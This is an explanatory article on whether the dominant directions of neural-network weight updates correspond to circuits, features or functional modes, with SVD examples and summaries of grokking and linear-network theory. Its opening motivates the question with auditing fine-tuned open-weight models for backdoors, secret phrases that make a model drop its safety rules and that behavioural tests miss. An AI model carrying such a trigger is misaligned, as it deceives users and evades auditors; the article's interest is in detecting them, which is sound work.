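# Do the dominant directions in neural network weight updates correspond to circuits, features or functional modes?

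## What the dominant directions of a weight update are, and three readings of them

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable values, called parameters, most of which are entries in matrices called weights. Training changes the parameters in many small steps so that the network makes fewer errors on a set of examples. A weight update is the change over one step, several steps or a whole run. It can involve billions of numbers, but a few directions often account for much of its size. A direction here is a fixed pattern of proportional change across all the weights, such as raising one weight by two units for every unit that another is lowered. A dominant direction accounts for an unusually large share of the update. Researchers disagree about what dominant directions are. Some interpret them as circuits, which are parts of the network's parameters that carry out an identifiable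 computation. Others interpret them as features, which are directions in the network's internal signals that represent a recognisable property of the input, or as functional modes, which are patterns in how the network's response changes from input to input. They may also be by-products of the optimiser, the algorithm that computes each training step.

The question matters in practice largely because of open-weight models, whose developers publish the parameters but often keep the training data private. Other people then fine-tune these models, that is, train them further on narrower data, and publish the results. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of a single model, Llama-2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. Any of them could contain a backdoor, a secret phrase that makes the model drop its safety rules. An auditor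 who watches the model process text will miss the backdoor unless the test texts happen to include something like the phrase. Comparing weights doesn't depend on the choice of test texts. The auditor subtracts the base model's weights from the fine-tuned model's and finds the main directions of the difference. If those directions have a readable meaning, the auditor can learn from them what the fine-tuning taught. If they don't, the auditor may still arrive at a plausible but wrong explanation.

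### Weights, activations and the residual stream

Parameters stay fixed once training ends, while activations are the numbers a network computes for each input. In the simplest case, a layer multiplies an incoming activation vector a by a weight matrix W and outputs Wa. If fine-tuning changes the matrix, the output for the same incoming vector changes by ΔW·a, where ΔW is the final matrix minus the starting one. Zhong and Raghunathan build on this identity because it converts a change in weights into a change in activations. It is exact for one layer at a time, but in a deep network the incoming a will usually have shifted as well, since the earlier layers changed too.

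In a transformer, the design behind today's language models, each word or word fragment has its own running vector, called the residual stream. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the fragment's original encoding and everything that earlier layers have added. Each layer takes a linear projection of the stream as input and adds its output back. Attention layers contain several heads that run in parallel, each moving information from one position in the text to another, while the MLP layers between them process each position separately. Because the heads' outputs add up, it makes sense to ask how much of a weight update falls on a single head. The stream has no preferred coordinates, since rotating it along with every matrix that touches it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore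 look for meaningful directions in the stream and expect little from its individual entries.

### Splitting a matrix into rank-one pieces

Singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

The input directions v are perpendicular unit vectors, and so are the output directions u. The singular values σ are ordered from largest to smallest. Each piece takes the component of the incoming activation a along v, multiplies it by σ, and adds that much of u to the output.

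The two-by-two matrix with rows (3, 4) and (6, 8) has rank one because its second row is twice the first. Up to scaling, its input direction is (3, 4) and its output direction is (1, 2). Multiplying it by the vector (3, 4) gives (25, 50), while multiplying it by the perpendicular vector (4, −3) gives (0, 0). Now suppose that fine-tuning changed a weight matrix by adding an update with rows (3.8, 3.4) and (5.6, 8.3). SVD splits this update into the matrix above, with singular value 11.2, and a remainder with rows (0.8, −0.6) and (−0.4, 0.3), with singular value 1.1. The squared singular values add up to the sum of the update's squared entries, so the first matrix accounts for 125 out of 126.25, or 99 percent. Papers often report this share as "explained variance", and it is the usual measure of dominance.

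Two properties of SVD limit how singular vectors can be interpreted. First, flipping the signs of u and v together leaves the piece unchanged, so u alone cannot show whether training pushed activations towards a concept or away from it. For the same reason, *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation* (2026) ignores sign when it compares singular vectors before and after fine-tuning. Second, when two singular values are nearly equal, a tiny change to the matrix can rotate their vectors into each other, so a direction is worth interpreting on its own only if its singular value is well separated from its neighbours.

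Weight differences also vary widely in how concentrated they are. *LoRA* (2021) introduced a form of fine-tuning that freezes the original weights and learns ΔW as the product of two thin matrices. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) uses an inner width of eight, so each ΔW has at most eight non-zero singular values. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix then has about 65,000 trainable numbers instead of 16.8 million. Because the method imposes this low rank, finding it reveals nothing about learning. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning on programming tasks, reports the opposite extreme in the difference between two 32-billion-parameter models. The ten largest singular values of each layer's difference explain only 10 to 19 percent of the variance, and the change is spread almost evenly over 62 of the 64 layers, so the update hardly has dominant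 directions to interpret.

### Four objects under one name

Researchers apply "dominant directions", or some near synonym, to at least four different mathematical objects.

The dominant directions can be defined without an update, as the top eigenvectors of the Hessian. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, which measures a network's error, with respect to every pair of parameters. Its top eigenvectors are the directions along which the loss curves most sharply around the current parameters. In *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*, Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018) found that the gradient soon comes to lie mostly in the subspace these eigenvectors span. However, *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* recounts that steps inside this subspace do not meaningfully reduce the loss.

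One can also apply SVD to a series of updates, by writing each step's parameter changes as one long vector and stacking the vectors into a matrix. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*, asked whether the resulting directions are circuits, features or something else. Xu uses a sliding window of 20 updates to the attention weights, where each update contains 131,072 numbers. When a gap separates a few leading singular values from the rest, Xu calls it the spectral edge. Honarvar (2026), in *Mode Dynamics*, instead stacks all the recorded updates of the whole model, which gives one fixed set of directions, each with an amplitude that rises and falls during training. Both papers have a single author and rely mainly on small models, which limits how far their results generalize.

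The displacement from initialisation is the sum of the updates so far, or equivalently the current parameters minus the initial ones. Its principal components are the directions that best summarise the trajectory, the sequence of parameter vectors that training passes through. These directions can differ from the main directions of the updates. Suppose a network has two parameters and takes 100 steps. Each step adds 0.01 to the first parameter and alternately adds 0.1 to the second or subtracts 0.1 from it. The second parameter accounts for 99 percent of the squared size of the updates but ends where it started, while the first has moved by 1. The top direction in an SVD of the updates is therefore the second parameter's oscillation, while the top principal component of the displacement mainly reflects the first parameter's steady drift.

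The last of the four objects is the SVD of each matrix's own ΔW at the end of training, as in the numerical example above. Its results can differ completely from those of a whole-model analysis, because a single direction in parameter space assigns one number to every weight, and those numbers need not form low-rank matrices. If training only added a growing multiple of the identity matrix to one weight matrix, the trajectory would lie along a single direction, but ΔW would have full rank and all its singular values would be equal.

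Xu (2026), in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, found something close to this in small transformers that learned three modular arithmetic tasks at once, where only the remainder after division by 97 counts. Networks trained on such tasks often show grokking, a sudden rise in test accuracy long after they have fitted the training data. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) reports that memorising takes hundreds of steps and generalisation takes thousands. Across 15 combinations of model size and training settings, Xu projected the total weight change onto the leading principal components of the trajectory, and between two and six components restored over 95 percent of the full model's accuracy on all three tasks. Keeping only the 64 largest of the 128 or 256 rank-one pieces of each matrix's ΔW gave accuracies from 3 to 87 percent. Pieces that held about 88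 percent of the squared size of the change left accuracy at chance, so the pieces that make up most of a weight change need not account for most of its function.

Xu describes these networks as globally low-rank and locally full-rank, so "the update is low-rank" can be true of one object and false of another in the same network. A result about the displacement is therefore not evidence about the singular vectors of a single ΔW, which need a separate test. Global low rank also doesn't mean that the solution can be stored in a few numbers, because each principal component has one entry for every parameter it covers.

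The weight matrix also has its own singular vectors, which may barely change even when ΔW has clear directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) reports this for fine-tuned versions of CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

### What each reading predicts

Under the circuit reading, a dominant direction is the part of the network that learned to do a particular job. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) defines a circuit as a subgraph that implements a specific algorithmic function. The first of two tests of this reading is localisation, which means the direction's weight should concentrate in a few heads, layers, matrices or learned components. This measurement needs a null baseline, the value expected if the direction had no special meaning. A direction spread evenly over eight heads puts 12.5 percent of its weight in each, so a head that holds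 14 percent is no sign of a circuit.

The other test is ablation, which means removing a component or direction to see what the network fails to do without it. If the direction is a circuit, one ability should fail and the others survive. Xu, in the three-task networks, scores this with a selectivity index, which is the accuracy lost on the target task minus the average lost on the other tasks, divided by the sum of the two. A score of 1 means that only the target task lost accuracy, and 0 means that all tasks lost it equally. Ten directions taken from one task's own gradients scored above 0.96, but removing any one of the trajectory's three leading directions broke all three tasks. A null result from ablation is harder to interpret. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) lists backup behaviour, which current circuit-finding methods handle badly,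 among the reasons for caution.

On the feature reading, a dominant direction represents a property that training taught the network to detect or express. "Feature" has no settled definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) finds that researchers use it for single neurons, for linear directions in activation space and for the components of circuits. Here it means a direction in activation space that represents a recognisable property of the input. Zhong and Raghunathan argue that the top singular vectors of ΔW correspond to newly acquired behaviours. *From Weights to Concepts* reports that after CLIP was fine-tuned on photographs of flowers, the leading singular vectors of ΔW matched phrases such as "alpine flowers".

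The feature reading predicts that the direction responds to a coherent set of inputs, and that moving the parameters along it changes activations along only a few directions. A rank-one piece of one matrix always changes the immediate output along the single direction u, so the second prediction can only be tested further downstream. For a direction that spans the whole model, the immediate changes in activations also test it. Testing coherence requires a baseline because, as Sharkey and colleagues warn, people who look at the inputs that most strongly activate a component can find plausible explanations even for arbitrary directions.

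Researchers usually look for features with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The dictionary depends on the data used to train it, so it will have no entry for a backdoor that never fires in those data. The SAE's reconstructions also lose information. Sharkey and colleagues report that replacing activations inside GPT-4 with the output of an SAE that had 16 million entries reduced the model's performance to that of one trained with a tenth of the computing power. So if an SAE fails to match a dominant direction, either the direction is not a feature or the dictionary missed it.

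On the functional-mode reading, a direction is interpreted by how moving the parameters along it changes the network's responses, regardless of where in the network its weight is concentrated. Xu nudges the parameters along a dominant direction, by half a percent of the overall size of the attention weights, and records how much the residual stream changes for each input. In a network that adds two numbers modulo 97, this sensitivity might rise and fall like a wave as the sum increases, even if the direction touches every head and disturbs activations in dozens of dimensions. Honarvar measures a mode's effect on the network's outputs by multiplying the rate at which outputs change along the mode by the distance training moved the parameters along it. Adding up these effects should approximately recover how the outputs changed. Honarvar finds that the modes along which the parameters move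 most need not be the ones that matter most for behaviour.

Every direction in parameter space produces some map of this kind, so the reading is informative only if the map is more orderly than the maps that random directions produce. How orderly a map looks also depends on the coordinates used to describe it. In modular arithmetic, the algebra of the task suggests which coordinates to try, but for language nobody knows the right ones in advance. A researcher who tries many coordinate systems and reports the best one will find some order by chance.

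A fourth possibility is that the direction reflects the training procedure and would look much the same whatever the network had learned. Weight decay, a common setting that shrinks every weight by a small fraction at each step, contributes nearly the same pattern each time (the current weights with their signs reversed), which can add up to a large displacement. Chance also concentrates movement in a few directions, because even a random walk has a leading principal component. *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking* (2026), also by Xu, found that one component held 68 to 83 percent of the variance of attention-weight trajectories, 5 to 20 standard deviations above a random-walk baseline. This rules out chance but not weight decay, since any steady drift will exceed a random-walk baseline.

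| Reading | Place in the parameters | Effect of ablation | Pattern over inputs and activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit | A few heads, layers or matrices | One ability fails, others survive | Matters on inputs that call for that ability |
| Feature | No firm prediction | The network loses its response to one property | A coherent set of inputs; activations change along few directions |
| Functional mode | Possibly everywhere | No prediction of a single lost ability | Orderly variation over inputs, even if activations change along many directions |
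| By-product of the optimiser or weight decay | Depends on the training settings | Often little loss of ability | No more order than random directions show; changes with the optimiser's settings |

More than one reading can be true of the same direction. A direction that sits in one attention head, responds only to plant names and varies smoothly with how botanical the text is would count as a circuit, a feature and a functional mode. A functional mode can be located anywhere in the network, so a circuit will often qualify as one too, and only directions that fail the localisation and feature tests can distinguish the functional-mode reading from the others. A direction linked to the training procedure can still matter to what the network learned. In the smallest of the three-task networks in *Global Low-Rank, Local Full-Rank*, raising weight decay tenfold brought grokking forward from about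 157,000 steps to about 25,000, so the pull towards smaller weights was part of how that network came to generalise.

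## What theory says about why updates are low-rank, and what it leaves open

Dominant directions arise partly from how training computes each step. The gradient of a weight matrix gives, for each weight, the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight increased. Gradient descent, the simplest optimiser, subtracts a small multiple of the gradient at each step, and this alone favours low-rank updates. In one kind of network simple enough to solve exactly, it also makes the circuit, feature and functional-mode interpretations agree. Practical networks differ from that case in several ways, each of which makes the interpretations diverge.

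### Gradients as sums of outer products

Take a layer that outputs z = Wa. The weight in row i and column j multiplies the j-th entry of a and adds the result to the i-th entry of z. By the chain rule, the loss therefore changes with that weight at the rate δᵢaⱼ, where δᵢ is the rate at which the loss changes with zᵢ. Over the whole matrix these products form δaᵀ, the outer product of the error signal δ and the activation a, which has rank one. A batch of N examples adds up N of them:

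G = δ₁a₁ᵀ + δ₂a₂ᵀ + … + δ_N a_Nᵀ

The rank of G cannot exceed the number of independent activations, the number of independent error signals, or N. *Low-Rank Learning by Design* (Baker, Pearlmutter and colleagues, 2024) extended this bound to linear networks, which apply no nonlinear function between layers. In such a network, the lowest-rank matrix limits the rank of every layer's gradient. A linear classifier with ten outputs has gradients of rank at most ten, however wide its layers are.

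For language models, this bound is usually too loose to limit the rank. Baker and colleagues point out that when a network reuses the same weights at every time step, the ranks from the different steps can add up. A transformer likewise reuses its weights at every position in a text. Eight texts of 1,000 tokens therefore contribute 8,000 outer products, enough for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix to reach full rank.

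A matrix of full rank can still have low effective rank, meaning that a few singular values are much larger than the rest. The gradient has low effective rank when the activations or the error signals cluster around a few directions. Suppose each activation aₙ is a common vector c plus a smaller deviation dₙ. The gradient is then the sum of (δ₁ + … + δ_N)cᵀ and the smaller terms δₙdₙᵀ. The first part has rank one for any number of examples, and it dominates unless the error signals largely cancel. Its input direction c is the component all the activations share, so c need not be something the network has just learned to detect.

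Measurements in language models are consistent with this. *AGZO* (2026) reports that the singular values of layer gradients fall off quickly, and that the gradients lie in a subspace that depends almost entirely on the layer's activations. The activations are concentrated in a few directions.

*Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (Sonthalia, Murray and Montúfar, 2025) analyses a network with one hidden layer whose inputs combine a spread-out bulk with a "spike", a single direction of extra variance. Two rank-one matrices approximate the first layer's gradient. The input direction of one is a sum of the bulk inputs, each weighted by the network's error on it, and the input direction of the other is the spike. With 10,000 examples, the error-driven matrix dominates while the spike's standard deviation is below roughly 10 times that of the bulk, provided that the errors don't correlate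 strongly with position along the spike. Both matrices matter between 10 and 100 times, and above that the spike matrix dominates. The balance also depends on the activation function, the nonlinear function applied to each number between layers. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, weakens the error-driven matrix. A dominant input direction may therefore show where the data vary most and reveal little about the task.

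A weight update is the sum of many gradients, so it inherits their dominant directions only if successive gradients share them. *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (2026) cites evidence that they often don't. Capturing 90 percent of the squared size of a full fine-tuning update takes a rank 10 to 100 times the typical LoRA rank, and updates from reinforcement learning and preference tuning reach 99.2 to 99.8 percent of the maximum rank. Those near-maximum ranks are compatible with a few dominant directions, because exact rank counts even tiny singular values. The rank needed to capture 90 percent of the squared size is harder to reconcile with a handful of directions summarising what fine-tuning did.

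*Spectral Edge Dynamics* (Xu, 2026), a theoretical companion to the functional-modes paper, offers a reason why a few directions might separate from the rest. In a simplified steady state, the movement along a direction is proportional to the gradient's component along it divided by the square root of the loss's curvature there. If the gradient has equal components along two directions with curvatures of 100 and 1, training moves the weights ten times as far along the flatter one. A gap in curvature thus produces a gap in the singular values of the updates, with the largest singular values belonging to the flattest directions.

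The account's weakest assumption is that the gradient components are comparable in size. Gur-Ari and colleagues found that the gradient lies mostly along the sharpest directions, and if its component along the sharp direction is more than ten times larger, the order of the directions reverses. The paper that makes this assumption is also inconsistent, because its opening assumptions place the dominant updates along the sharpest directions. The account explains how a gap could arise, but not which directions would be above it.

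### An exact solution for linear networks

*Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) studies a linear network with one hidden layer, which computes W₂W₁x and is trained on squared error by gradient descent with very small steps. The paper assumes whitened inputs, which are uncorrelated and equally variable in every direction. Adding up the outer products for W₁ then gives the gradient −W₂ᵀ(C − W₂W₁), where C is the input-output correlation matrix, the sum of yxᵀ over the training examples, and y is the target output. The data therefore influence learning only through C.

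SVD splits C into modes s·uvᵀ. Each mode is an association between an input pattern v and an output pattern u, with strength s. If the inputs are plants and animals and the outputs are their properties, one mode might link being a plant to having roots and leaves. Suppose the network starts with one hidden direction r for each mode, perpendicular to the others. The first layer then contains p·rvᵀ and the second contains q·urᵀ, where p and q are the two layers' strengths for that mode. They obey

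τ dp/dt = q(s − pq) and τ dq/dt = p(s − pq)

where τ is the inverse of the learning rate. Each layer's growth is proportional to the other layer's strength, so a mode that starts weak grows slowly at first and then quickly. With p = q, their product m follows

m(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/m₀)

where m₀ is the starting value. Setting m to s/2 gives the half-learning time, (τ/2s)·ln(s/m₀ − 1). For a strong mode with s = 3 and m₀ = 0.01 this is 0.95τ, and for a weak mode with s = 1 it is 2.30τ. When the strong mode is half-learned, the weak one has reached only 0.06.

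The solution shows why updates can be low-rank even if the task has many modes. The strong mode accounts for 99.9 percent of the squared change in the product W₂W₁ at 0.95τ, and for 90 percent by the end of training. The result also depends on which updates and weights are analyzed. An SVD of recent updates returns the strong mode at 0.95τ but the weak one at 2.30τ, when the strong mode has nearly stopped growing. In the first layer alone, each mode's strength grows from 0.1 to the square root of s, so the strong mode ends with only 77 percent of the squared change.

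This staging depends on the hidden layer. *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks* (2018) reports that in a network with a single weight matrix, essentially all modes develop at the same time, along exponential curves. Starting from zero, every mode would reach half its final strength at 0.69τ.

In the two-layer linear network, the circuit, feature and functional-mode readings all describe the same object. The mode's part of the first-layer update is the weight direction rvᵀ, where v is an input pattern and r is the hidden activation direction that represents it. The resulting change in output is u. Removing rvᵀ deletes one association and leaves the others intact, as expected of a circuit. The activation along r responds to a coherent set of inputs, as expected of a feature, and the effect on the output varies in an orderly way across inputs, as expected of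 a functional mode.

Some of the assumptions can be relaxed. Saxe and colleagues found that the formula closely approximated linear networks that started from small random weights, even though the modes interfere with one another at first. A nonlinear network with tanh units learned similarly on a task of 32 items with 1,000 properties each, but they warn that this probably depends on the problem.

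### How the three readings come apart

Applying a nonlinear function can raise a matrix's rank. For example, the matrix with rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1) has rank one, but ReLU turns it into the identity matrix, which has rank two. Baker and colleagues note that the singular values after a nonlinear function therefore have no simple relation to those of the weights before it.

In *Make Haste Slowly*, Jarvis, Klein and colleagues (2025) studied how ReLU affects the modes. Each input switches some hidden units off, so the network behaves like several linear pathways, each of which learns from the examples that activate it. In one task, a network received an item and one of three contexts and had to output the item's properties, some of which applied only in a given context. The trained network behaved as if it had one shared pathway and three others, each active in two contexts, rather than one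 pathway per context. Each of the three produced outputs for all three contexts, and the other pathways cancelled the resulting errors. Adding contexts or hidden layers strengthened this sharing. Each pathway still has well-defined modes, but removing one damages several abilities and exposes errors that it used to cancel, so the circuit reading would fail its ablation test even though the network's structure is orderly.

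The exact solution extends to deeper networks only if the output directions of each matrix match the input directions of the next, so that each mode passes through without mixing. Even then, each association occupies a rank-one piece in every layer, so an SVD of a single ΔW finds only part of it. The function a network computes also doesn't determine its hidden activations. Replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹, for an invertible matrix Q, leaves W₂W₁ unchanged but changes the hidden activations. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that two-layer linear networks can compute the same function with different representations, and different functions with similar ones. Networks that tolerate random parameter changes have less freedom and must use task-specific representations. An interpretable activation direction is therefore evidence about one particular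 solution, and another network with the same behaviour may not have that direction.

A network may also represent more features than it has dimensions, which researchers call superposition. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) uses a toy model in which a matrix compresses many rarely present features into a few hidden dimensions. With five features in two dimensions, the matrix's columns can point to the corners of a regular pentagon, and the true mechanisms are five rank-one matrices, one for each column. SVD splits a matrix with two rows into at most two rank-one pieces, so it cannot recover all five. The two singular values are also equal for a regular pentagon, so any pair of perpendicular directions is an equally valid answer. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) concludes that SVD cannot identify mechanisms in superposition, although earlier studies did find interpretable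 structure with it.

### Low-rank training in nonlinear networks

Theory has recently recovered part of the linear result for nonlinear networks. Xu, Yaras and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Low-Rank Training Dynamics in MLPs with Smooth Activations*, studied MLPs, which in this usage are whole networks made of weight matrices with a nonlinear function between them. (Their first author, Alec Xu, is not the Xu of the grokking studies.) Their theorem covers a network with two matrices and a smooth nonlinear function whose slope and curvature are bounded. It assumes that:

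- the inputs are whitened, and have more than twice as many dimensions d as the network has outputs K;
- the hidden layer is at least as wide as the input;
- the first matrix starts as a small multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and the second matrix never changes;
- training uses gradient descent on the squared error over all the data at once.

Under these conditions there are fixed coordinates, computable from the starting weights and the first gradient, in which the first matrix splits into four blocks. One block is the main one, with 2K columns. When the hidden layer is exactly as wide as the input, it measures 2K by 2K. With p = d − 2K, the change in each of the other blocks at one step, divided by √p, is at most a constant times

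η·√(σ₁²A²/p + σ²_(K+1))

where η is the step size, σ₁ and σ_(K+1) are the gradient's largest and (K+1)-th singular values, and A measures how far its K leading directions have turned since the start. If the gradient had rank K and its leading directions never turned, all the learning would take place in the main block. The theorem doesn't prove that the gradient behaves this way. A further result shows that the bound is small early in training and shrinks again later, but it relies on assumptions drawn from the experiments.

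In simulations with 64 input dimensions, 72 hidden units and four outputs, almost all of the change in the first weight matrix occurred in the main block, which contained 128 of the matrix's 4,608 entries. The weights of ReLU networks changed much more outside the corresponding subspace. The pattern held in four-layer networks with smooth activation functions and, more loosely, with raw inputs and with the optimisers Adam and Muon.

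The team then tested whether a network could learn inside the subspace. On Fashion MNIST, a set of clothing images in ten classes, they trained four-layer networks whose inner matrices were 20 wide instead of 784. Networks started in the subspace nearly matched the full-width networks, while those started in random subspaces of the same size got stuck at a clearly worse solution. In the image classifier VGG-16, a narrow final section matched the full one when the whole model was trained, but lagged by about 5 to 10 percentage points when the earlier layers were frozen.

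These results support the claim that training happens in a small subspace, and they suggest where that subspace comes from. When the starting weights are small, the first gradient is roughly the input-output correlation matrix mapped back through the fixed second layer. The subspace therefore depends on the labels as well as the starting weights, but it is fixed before the network has learned anything. The theorem doesn't show that particular directions in the subspace are meaningful, which the feature reading would require. It also doesn't cover language models, which have tens of thousands of outputs, far more than half the dimensions of a typical activation. Xu and colleagues leave transformers to future work.

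### Directions that change the weights but not the function

A network's weights can change without changing what the network does. *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs* (Ger and Barak, 2026) examines this in recurrent networks, which feed their own activity back through a weight matrix at each moment. Ger and Barak restrict that matrix to rank one, so that four vectors describe the whole network: the input weights, the output weights and the two vectors that make up the recurrent matrix. In a linear network, four dot products between these vectors, which they call loss-visible, determine the output. The other two dot products and the four squared lengths are loss-invisible because they don't affect the output or the loss, but they do affect how the network learns.

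In one experiment, two networks with the same visible quantities but different invisible ones gave identical outputs, even when the researchers added noise to the input. Once training began, the outputs diverged, and one network's loss stalled on a plateau that the other did not encounter. In another experiment, a network learned task A, then task B, then task A again. Under plain gradient descent, all ten quantities returned to their earlier values. When the researchers added noise to the training targets, the invisible quantities drifted while the visible ones stayed almost unchanged. Adam also breaks the conservation law that had held the invisible quantities in place. An SVD of the updates made during such a drift could return a dominant direction that has no effect on behaviour.

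Which quantities are invisible depends on the architecture. If a nonlinear function replaces the linear one, three of the six invisible quantities affect the output. Ger and Barak trained 20 of these nonlinear networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained all of them on the same third task. After they added a little noise to the measurements, a classifier could still infer the earlier task from the invisible quantities, but its accuracy on the visible ones fell to chance. A weight direction can therefore reflect a network's training history without affecting its current function. The analysis covers only rank-one recurrent matrices, and its nonlinear part assumes that the entries of the four vectors stay close to a normal distribution. How much of a language model's update is invisible in this sense remains open.

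### Why SVD need not return mechanisms

Suppose fine-tuning adds two mechanisms of equal strength to one matrix. One reads the input direction (1, 0) and writes to the first output. The other reads (0.5, 0.866), which is 60 degrees away, and writes to the second output. Their sum is the matrix ΔW with rows (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.866). Its squared singular values are 1.5 and 0.5, so the dominant singular component accounts for 75 percent of the squared Frobenius norm. That component has output direction (0.707, 0.707) and an input direction halfway between the two that the mechanisms read, so it mixes the mechanisms equally and corresponds to neither.

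An ablation shows the error. The input (0.866, −0.5) is perpendicular to the second mechanism's input direction, so it drives only the first, and ΔW maps it to (0.866, 0). With the top piece alone, the output is (0.433, 0.433), which activates both mechanisms equally. With the top piece removed, the output is (0.433, −0.433), so the first mechanism runs at half strength and the second runs in reverse. A researcher could conclude that fine-tuning taught one broad ability, when it taught two. SVD mixes the mechanisms because its pieces must be perpendicular on both the input and the output side, and training doesn't guarantee that mechanisms are perpendicular. Parameter decomposition, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) surveys, instead looks for components such that only a few contribute to the output on any given input.

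When the two mechanisms are equally strong, the singular vectors mix them evenly even if their input directions barely overlap. At 89 degrees apart, the mixtures would still be even, though the top piece would hold only 51 percent of the update's squared norm. A difference in strength separates the mechanisms better than a smaller overlap does. If the first mechanism were twice as strong in the 60-degree example, the top piece's output direction would lie 17 degrees from the first mechanism's, and 92 percent of its squared length would fall on that mechanism's output. An SVD is therefore most reliable when fine-tuning added one change much stronger than the rest.

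Wedin's theorem limits how far a perturbation can rotate a matrix's leading singular vectors, and the limit is looser when the singular values are close together. In the form given by *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (2026), the sine of the angle by which a leading subspace rotates is at most the size of the perturbation divided by the gap between the original singular values inside the subspace and the perturbed ones outside it. If the two largest singular values are 10 and 5, a perturbation of size 0.2 rotates the top direction by at most about 2.4 degrees. If they are 10 and 9, the limit is about 14 degrees, and for a perturbation of size 0.5 the theorem gives no guarantee.

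Gaps this narrow occur in practice. In Xu's analysis of updates to the 124-million-parameter language model GPT-2, the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values was about 1.12. Honarvar notes that the subspace the directions span can still be stable. A claim about what three leading directions do together can therefore be sound even if a claim about any one of them is not.

The top direction of an update also depends on how the network's weights are scaled. In a ReLU network, you can double all the weights coming into a hidden unit and halve all those going out without changing any output. Applied to the first output in the 60-degree example, this doubles the first row of ΔW to (2, 0). The result is the same matrix as when the first mechanism was twice as strong, so the top direction shifts from an even mixture to 92 percent one mechanism. Training also depends on the scaling, as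 *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) points out for gradient descent. After the doubling, the gradient for the incoming weights is half as large and the weights are twice as large, so the relative change in the unit's response to its inputs at each step is a quarter as large.

*The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization* (2023) explains that geometric results stay the same under a change of coordinates if the metric, the rule for measuring lengths and angles, is transformed accordingly. Researchers still have to choose which metric to start from. Ordinary SVD, for example, uses a metric that treats a unit change in any weight as equally large, whatever its effect on the output.

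## Small transformers trained on modular arithmetic

Modular arithmetic (for example, 60 + 50 = 13 modulo 97) is a convenient test case because researchers know the algorithm that a small network learns for it. They can therefore compare the dominant directions of training with the computation that the finished network performs. Xu makes the main case for the functional-mode reading on such tasks in *Spectral Edge Dynamics Reveal Functional Modes of Learning*. The argument relies on an earlier account of the circuit for modular addition.

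### The Fourier circuit for addition

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer with four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons to add two numbers modulo 113. They trained it on 30 percent of the 12,769 possible pairs. The network fitted those pairs within about 1,400 passes through the training data but answered unseen pairs correctly only after about 10,000.

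The trained network adds numbers by rotation around a circle. It represents each number a by the cosine and sine of the angle 2πka/113, where the whole number k is the frequency, the number of times the points go round the circle as a runs through its range. The attention and MLP layers then multiply the cosines and sines for a and b to get those for a + b, using identities such as cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y. The output layer gives each candidate answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct.

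A single frequency barely separates the right answer from some wrong ones. At k = 14, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one unit short of a full turn of 113. The same wrong answer scores −0.990 at k = 35. The network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and only the right answer scores highly on all of them.

Ablations support this account. The matrix that maps MLP neurons to output scores has almost exactly rank ten, with one cosine and one sine direction for each of five frequencies. When Nanda and colleagues kept only the neurons' activity along those ten directions, the loss halved. When they removed that activity and kept the rest, the loss rose from 0.00000024 to 5.27, which is worse than giving every answer the same probability. The network therefore contains a circuit that divides naturally by frequency. The frequencies don't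 line up with attention heads, because two heads multiply cosines and sines at one frequency each, while the other two amplify all five frequencies. The ten directions also count as features, because each represents the cosine or sine of the sum's angle.

The circuit formed gradually between training passes 1,400 and 9,400, while test accuracy stayed low. Test accuracy then jumped as weight decay removed what was left of the memorised answers. The updates made around this jump, known as grokking, may therefore reflect the removal of memorised answers more than the learning of the circuit. Xu (2026) later reported in *The Lifecycle of the Spectral Edge* that weight decay drives the leading update direction at grokking in two other tasks.

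### The spectral edge in 36 runs

For the functional-modes paper, Xu trained two-layer transformers with about 290,000 parameters on six operations modulo 97, using half of the 9,409 input pairs. Xu ran each operation with three random seeds and with weight decay set to 1 or 0, for a total of 36 runs. With weight decay, the models grokked a + b, a − b, a·b and a² + b² within 5,000 steps, but not a² + ab + b² or a³ + ab, which Xu used as controls.

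Xu places the spectral edge at the largest ratio between neighbouring singular values in each 20-update window, weighted towards gaps that leave most of the updates' size above them, and calls the directions below the gap the bulk. Xu also tracked the difference between the second and third singular values, which shrank 15-fold to 110-fold in all 12 grokking runs but only about 1.2-fold in runs on the same operations without weight decay. One of the 12 runs on the other two operations showed a comparable fall.

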